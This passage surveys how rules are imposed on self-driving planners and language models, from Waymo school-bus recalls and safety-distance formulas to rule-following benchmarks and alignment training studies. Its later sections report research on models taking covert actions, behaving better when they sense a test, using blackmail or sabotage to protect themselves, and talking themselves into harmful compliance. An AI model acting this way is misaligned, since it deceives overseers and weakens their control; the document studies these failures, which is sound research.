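In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether a remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the remedy. The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus safety violations, and Atlanta's public schools had documented six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

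Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often they happened before and after the fix. Most could have come after the fix even if they had become less frequent. For example, 10 incidents in the two months before it and 12 in the four months after would be a fall from five a month to three. The fix would still be incomplete, since incidents continued.

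The query is partly meant to find out what caused the later incidents. The regulators haven't yet named a failed component for those incidents in their public documents.

### Closed freeways and red lights

Waymo had a second problem with road closures. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

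The wrong priority resembles the original school-bus fault, and better rules might correct it. They would not help if the system didn't recognise a construction zone. Waymo's update, which all its driverless cars had by 29 June, therefore addressed both priorities and recognition. It also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered another construction closure. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), one of them tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Programmers can overlook exceptions to normal driving such as a closure guarded by police, and recordings may rarely contain them. But it isn't public whether this failure came from perception, learned planning or written priorities.

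Construction zones are difficult for other planners too. In *Mosaic*'s test of ten simulated construction scenes, a rule-based planner, a planner that combines learning with rules, and a combination of those two planners all scored about 18 out of 100. The simulator supplied the positions of the obstacles, so poor perception can't fully explain the low scores.

In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, after reports that some cars using it had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars. Tesla has described the system as an end-to-end network trained on video of human driving, so the case may eventually provide more direct evidence about learned planners than Waymo's does. However, opening an investigation does not establish that there is a defect or what caused it.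 Tesla's system also requires a human driver to supervise it, so an incident can involve both a mistake by the system and a driver who failed to correct it.

### Fewer injuries despite broken rules

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reports its finding that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from the company itself, but it is compatible with the violations, because

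injuries = violations × (injuries per violation) + injuries without a violation.

A car can break one kind of traffic rule more often and still injure fewer people if it rarely hits anyone when doing so, or if it prevents many other crashes. According to Waymo's school-bus report, the sensors and software for avoiding people and collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. By contrast, a human driver who fails to notice a bus may also fail to notice a child.

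An average over all crashes is also a poor measure of safety in rare situations. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance, one of them beside a school bus. A driverless fleet that had 180 injury crashes over the same distance, five of them beside school buses, would have 82% fewer overall but five times as many beside school buses.

The lack of collisions in the cases that led to citations doesn't rule this out. If each of the 12 cars had a 22% chance of hitting someone, there would be about a 5% chance that none did. The true risk was probably far lower, but 12 cases are too few to show that.

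Injuries can also occur when a car isn't known to have broken any rule. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

### End-to-end learning

Developers disagree about how to combine driving rules with learning. Supporters of end-to-end learning want a network to turn camera images into a driving path with few or no hand-written steps. Dauner and colleagues summarise its appeal as less manual design and easier scaling to more data. The network can also use details that a list of detected objects would omit, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road.

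The scores of WA-JEPA and GIGAFLOW show that learned driving systems can outperform good rule-based planners, although GIGAFLOW receives objects' positions rather than images. But a good score doesn't guarantee that a network obeys any particular law. The ROAD-R study, for example, found that video models broke rules. When regulators require a new rule, developers of a purely end-to-end system must change its training and hope that the network learns the rule without losing other skills.

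### Learning with a safety check

In a more cautious design, networks propose a path and a hand-written program checks it, much like the action filter on the warehouse robot. *Mosaic* combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some hand-written selection rules. The checker rejects a path if it predicts that the car would be at fault in a collision within two seconds. A scoring formula is used to choose among the remaining paths, and the car brakes hard if there are none.

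The combined system scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly more than GIGAFLOW. It caused 16 collisions in the 1,118 scenes, compared with 40 when the checker was switched off. With the checker and only one planner, it caused 15 or 17, depending on the planner. The checker therefore reduced collisions, while the second planner improved the score in other ways, such as progress along the route.

An inspection of the 16 collisions found that no planner could have avoided ten of them, for example because the cars were already touching when the scene began. The simulator had wrongly classed two others as the car's fault. In the remaining four, the program applied its rule correctly but to a wrong prediction, because the recorded positions were noisy and the checker's forecast assumes that other road users keep the same speed and direction.

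### Formal safety distances

Another approach replaces the forecast with a worst case. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules of this kind in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. During its reaction time ρ, the car behind may still accelerate at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front may brake as hard as B. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 40 metres.

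As long as these assumptions hold, the car behind can always stop in time, whatever its planner has learned. On a wet road where b is only 3, the car would need a gap of about 59 metres, and could crash if it kept only 40. As with the warehouse robot, caution has a drawback, because other drivers may move into the larger gaps. The formula also depends on correct measurements of distance and speed.

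Keeping a safe distance satisfies only part of traffic law. A car can leave plenty of room on every side and still break the law by passing a school bus whose signals are on. To prevent this, developers have to write a separate rule about school buses and decide which other rules it overrides. The car must also be able to detect when the signals are on.

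## Rules given to language models in words

A developer can give a language model a rule in ordinary English, such as "refuse refunds after 30 days", without turning it into a formula or a program. But the model has to interpret the rule, for example by working out whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery, and nothing prevents it from giving an answer that breaks the rule. A penalty in the loss at least pushes the parameters towards compliance, and a built-in constraint or a sound checker guarantees compliance.

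Developers can put a written rule in the prompt (the text the model receives with each request) or teach it to the model during training. A rule in the prompt is easy to change and takes effect at once. A rule taught in training does not have to appear in the prompt, but it works only if the model retains it and applies it in the right cases.

### Baggage fees, basketball contracts and taxes

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models follow rules given in the prompt, using 816 problems based on 95 real rules. The models had to calculate American Airlines baggage fees or US income tax, or decide whether NBA teams' transactions complied with the league's agreement with its players. Each prompt included the case and the relevant rule book, which was up to about 20,000 tokens long. A hand-written program calculated the correct fees and taxes, and people who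 knew the NBA's rules wrote the basketball cases.

The models made three kinds of error:

- Missed rule: one bag was both overweight, with a fee of $200, and oversized, with a fee of $30. Only the higher fee applies, but the model charged $230.
- Misapplied rule: a team below the salary cap could offer a player up to $7,982,587 for the first year. The model used a similar rule for teams above the cap, which allows $12,812,569.
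- Wrong arithmetic: 24% of $146,144 is $35,074.56, but the model wrote $35,094.56.

Models tended to miss rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as fees for heavy bags. They also did worse when the prompt included irrelevant rules.

A low error rate on each rule can make most final answers wrong. On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o used 91% of the rules it needed and applied about 95% of them correctly, but it got none of the 100 final answers right. If a calculation has 20 steps and each is right 95% of the time, the result is right only about 36% of the time. Letting models write and run Python code improved their scores considerably, but many errors remained. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) goes further by turning written policies into formal logic.

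### Newer scores and faulty answer keys

In 2024, the best model, o1-preview, solved about 40% of the tax problems without a worked example. In November 2026, Xiao and Cai gave the same problems to three newer models (*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, 2026). GPT-6 Luna solved 80% according to the original answer key, and 87% after they corrected a mistake in the key. On the corrected key, Haiku 5.5 solved 75% and Gemma 4 31B solved 73%. The tax rules were the same, so the improvement came mainly from the models, which is consistent with the bitter lesson.

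The mistake was in the hand-written program that calculated the answers used for marking. One line of the tax form says to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case, the program subtracted 8,192 from 7,102 and kept the result of −1,090, so it calculated a refund of $387 instead of a bill for $703. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers. Before the correction, a model could lose marks for following the written rule.

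Another tax benchmark had a worse fault, a scoring program that deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai fixed this and a related problem with answers of zero, the three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, although their answers had not changed. Low scores on these benchmarks may therefore be poor evidence of the models' ability. Xiao and Cai also found a reference program that reached the correct total of $4,000 in tax exemptions by counting the taxpayer's father twice and leaving out the taxpayer, so a correct total doesn't prove that a program followed the rule.

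Some policies don't determine an answer. Xiao and Cai note that the baggage problems don't specify how to divide a passenger's allowance among the bags. Telling the model to choose the cheapest division would settle this, but would add a rule that the original task lacked.

Scores on the basketball problems are lower. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) divided the NBA's agreement into 195 short rules and used a program to select about 21 of them for each problem. DeepSeek-V4 solved 44.2% of 156 problems with the selected rules, more than when it received all 195. A problem counted as solved only if the model gave the right verdict, transaction and team.

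### Finding a rule and applying it

RuleArena states the facts of each case in a short description, but people at work often have to collect such facts from several files. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 240 tasks that require this and tests 11 recent models on them. The models could search the files and run code. Each task needed about nine rules on average, many of which depended on one another.

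The researchers gave each model three tests: identifying the relevant rules and how they depend on one another, applying rules that experts had selected and checked, and doing the whole task from the original documents. The table gives the percentage scores for GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best average on all three.

| Field | Identify the rules | Apply given rules | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 65.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
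| Game rules | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Software policy | 67.4 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 64.8 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Procurement | 57.8 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| PostgreSQL (a database program) | 47.3 | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 60.4 | 55.3 |

Giving the model the correct rules raised its average score by only five points, so most of its failures came from applying the rules to scattered facts. The exception was procurement, where the score rose 16 points. The PostgreSQL tasks needed about 14 rules on average and the tax tasks about 12, so the number of rules doesn't explain the low PostgreSQL scores. The 11 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers had used to build the tasks.

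GPT-6 Luna solved 87% of RuleArena's tax problems but scored 43% on the tax tasks in RuleTrek. The two sets differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that a good score on neatly described cases is a poor predictor of performance on a folder of documents.

A model can apply a rule correctly in its reasoning and then give a final answer that contradicts it. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) describes a case about reclaiming value added tax on a computer for private use. The model's reasoning was that the buyer was not eligible and that the answer should be negative, but its final answer was positive.

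### Adding worked examples to the rules

Written rules alone do not always give a model everything it needs. With the same rules in the prompt, adding a single worked example of the easiest kind raised o1-preview's accuracy on RuleArena's hardest baggage problems from 21% to 46%. On the harder basketball problems, though, an example generally lowered accuracy.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in both directions. The researchers asked models to translate the rules and each case into a program in the logic language Prolog, then ran the program. On 80 hard baggage problems, worked examples raised o3's score from 18.5% to 90.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 5.7% to 85.8%. On 35 hard tax problems, the examples lowered o3's score from 44.4% to 15.2%. The examples also showed the models how to write such programs, so the gains don't come only from a better understanding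 of the rules.

Wrong information in the prompt can also make a model solve fewer problems. Xiao and Cai gave three models 69 bankruptcy problems along with intermediate results from an existing benchmark, but some of those results were wrong for the task. Haiku 5.5 solved 50 problems with these results, 68 with corrected results and all 69 without any. The other two models' scores changed much less.

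### Customer-service agents

The τ-bench family tests whether a model keeps to a company's policy during a conversation. One language model plays a customer, for example one who wants to change a flight. The model being tested has the policy, access to a database and tools for making changes. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The model passes a task if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its replies contain the required information.

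A later version, τ²-bench, adds telecom support tasks, in which the model must guide customers in using tools of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on these tasks, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the airline tasks in October 2026, at 80.2%, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*. Scores are much lower when the model must first find the relevant policy. *FraudBench* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models did poorly on τ-Knowledge, a banking version with about 700 documents.

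Companies also need to know whether an agent will follow the policy every time. The benchmark therefore has a measure called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 41%, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 80%.

These scores are only a rough measure of compliance. When the policy requires the agent to refuse a request, the correct result may be an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing could pass. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tasks are impossible or have more than one right answer, and *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. In December 2025, the leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew one agent's results because the examples in its prompt included test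 tasks.

### Teaching a safety policy

Developers also want models to follow rules that are not in the prompt, such as a policy on dangerous requests. In earlier methods, they used a written policy to decide which answers were good, then trained the model on those judgments. The model never received the policy, so it had to infer the rules from the labelled examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the policy's text and how to reason from it:

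1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it safety-related requests along with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes out its reasoning, with references to the policy, and then an answer.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. They remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. It now has to recall the policy by itself.
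5. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the scoring model rewards answers that follow the policy.

In one test, a user asked how a pornographic website could take payments that the police couldn't trace. The user disguised the request by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The trained model, o1, decoded the message, recalled that the policy forbids helping people evade the law, and refused.

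OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 was better at refusing harmful requests that users had disguised, and it also refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also reports that o1 generalised strongly to safety situations outside the training distribution. But o1 differed from GPT-4o both in its knowledge of the policy and in reasoning at length before answering, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

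### The test against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used the same method to discourage covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a short version of the rules they taught. The main one forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat unclear cases as violations, and make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations.

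The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that different people had built separately from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is good evidence that the training worked beyond its own examples, although some serious failures remained.

The effect was smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, though the two tests used different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable. However, the trained models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited the models' reasoning to remove remarks about being in a test, and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.

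The experiment compared each model before and after training. The training combined written rules, reasoning about them and additional examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Reasons compared with demonstrations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, came closer to separating them. It used fictional situations in which a model could protect itself or reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

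They then generated new answers for situations from the same collection, this time with an extra instruction telling the model to think carefully about its role and to respect rules and norms. They deleted this instruction before training, so only its effect on the answers remained. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but the new answers contained more discussion of why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

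The starting model was the same in both cases, and extended thinking was off, so the reasons were part of the visible answers. The researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples is unlikely to explain the difference. But the sets could still have contained different amounts of text, and the new answers may have been better in other ways too.

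In another dataset, the user faced the moral dilemma and the assistant gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. The advice also led to better results on a broader set of tests. A model had rewritten each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting both improved the answers and brought them closer to the written principles, so this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

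### Rules that no example demonstrates

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data more strictly. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A written charter bases the choice on a crew's qualifications and how much work it has already had, while a rival rule gives the job to the cheapest crew.

One copy of GLM-4.5-Air was trained on documents about the charter, and another on documents about choosing the cheapest crew. Both were then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two rules gave the same answer. In later tests where the rules gave different answers, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Because the examples fit both rules, much as in the bracket experiments, the documents determined which rule each model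 usually followed.

The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the cheapest crew got the job against the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it could still describe and endorse the charter in conversation. This is somewhat reasonable, because the cheapest-crew rule now fitted every example and the charter fitted only 98%. But real training data often contain a few examples that break the intended rule.

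In a further test, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. A model trained on the charter documents followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents.

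Some of the documents contained worked cases of the two missing clauses. When the researchers replaced these documents with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, models trained on examples of only some of the rules. As this training went on, they became less likely to follow the rules that had no examples. The researchers trained only one model for most conditions, so they could not measure how much the results would vary.

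### Rule, reasoning or extra data

Models trained on written rules usually also receive more text about the subject, and they often reason longer before answering. Either difference could explain an improvement in robustness, so a study must rule out both to show that the rules themselves helped.

Text on the same subject with the opposite message is a better control than unrelated text of the same length, which controls for the amount of data but not its subject. The experiment with the two crew rules used this better control, and its models behaved differently from each other, so the content of the documents mattered. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar comparison with the opposite result. One model trained on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, and another trained on the same amount about systems that behave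 badly. A third trained on neither set, and all three then had the same reasoning training.

The two sets of documents had opposite effects on questions resembling them. In more varied conversations, both models generally behaved as well as the third model or better, and neither was consistently ahead of the other. In tests where the models carried out tasks, all three had about the same average. The improvement in conversation may have come from training on documents about the subject, whatever their message. However, the documents described how AI systems behaved in particular situations instead of teaching a general set of rules. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

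Dou and colleagues kept the rules in the prompt fixed, varied how much the model reasoned, and found no consistent improvement from longer reasoning. Reasoning can also undermine a rule. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after training on mathematics or programming, some models invented harmless explanations for harmful requests and then complied. In a reinforcement learning version of the crew experiment, the model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

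Written principles may not be necessary for broad improvements in behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations that called for beneficial behaviour. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when users tried to undermine them.

None of these experiments varies the rule, the reasoning and the examples independently. A study that did would need eight versions of one model, one for each combination of the three, with unrelated text replacing whatever was left out. It would also need rules that no example demonstrates, because good examples alone were enough to teach the five demonstrated clauses of the charter.
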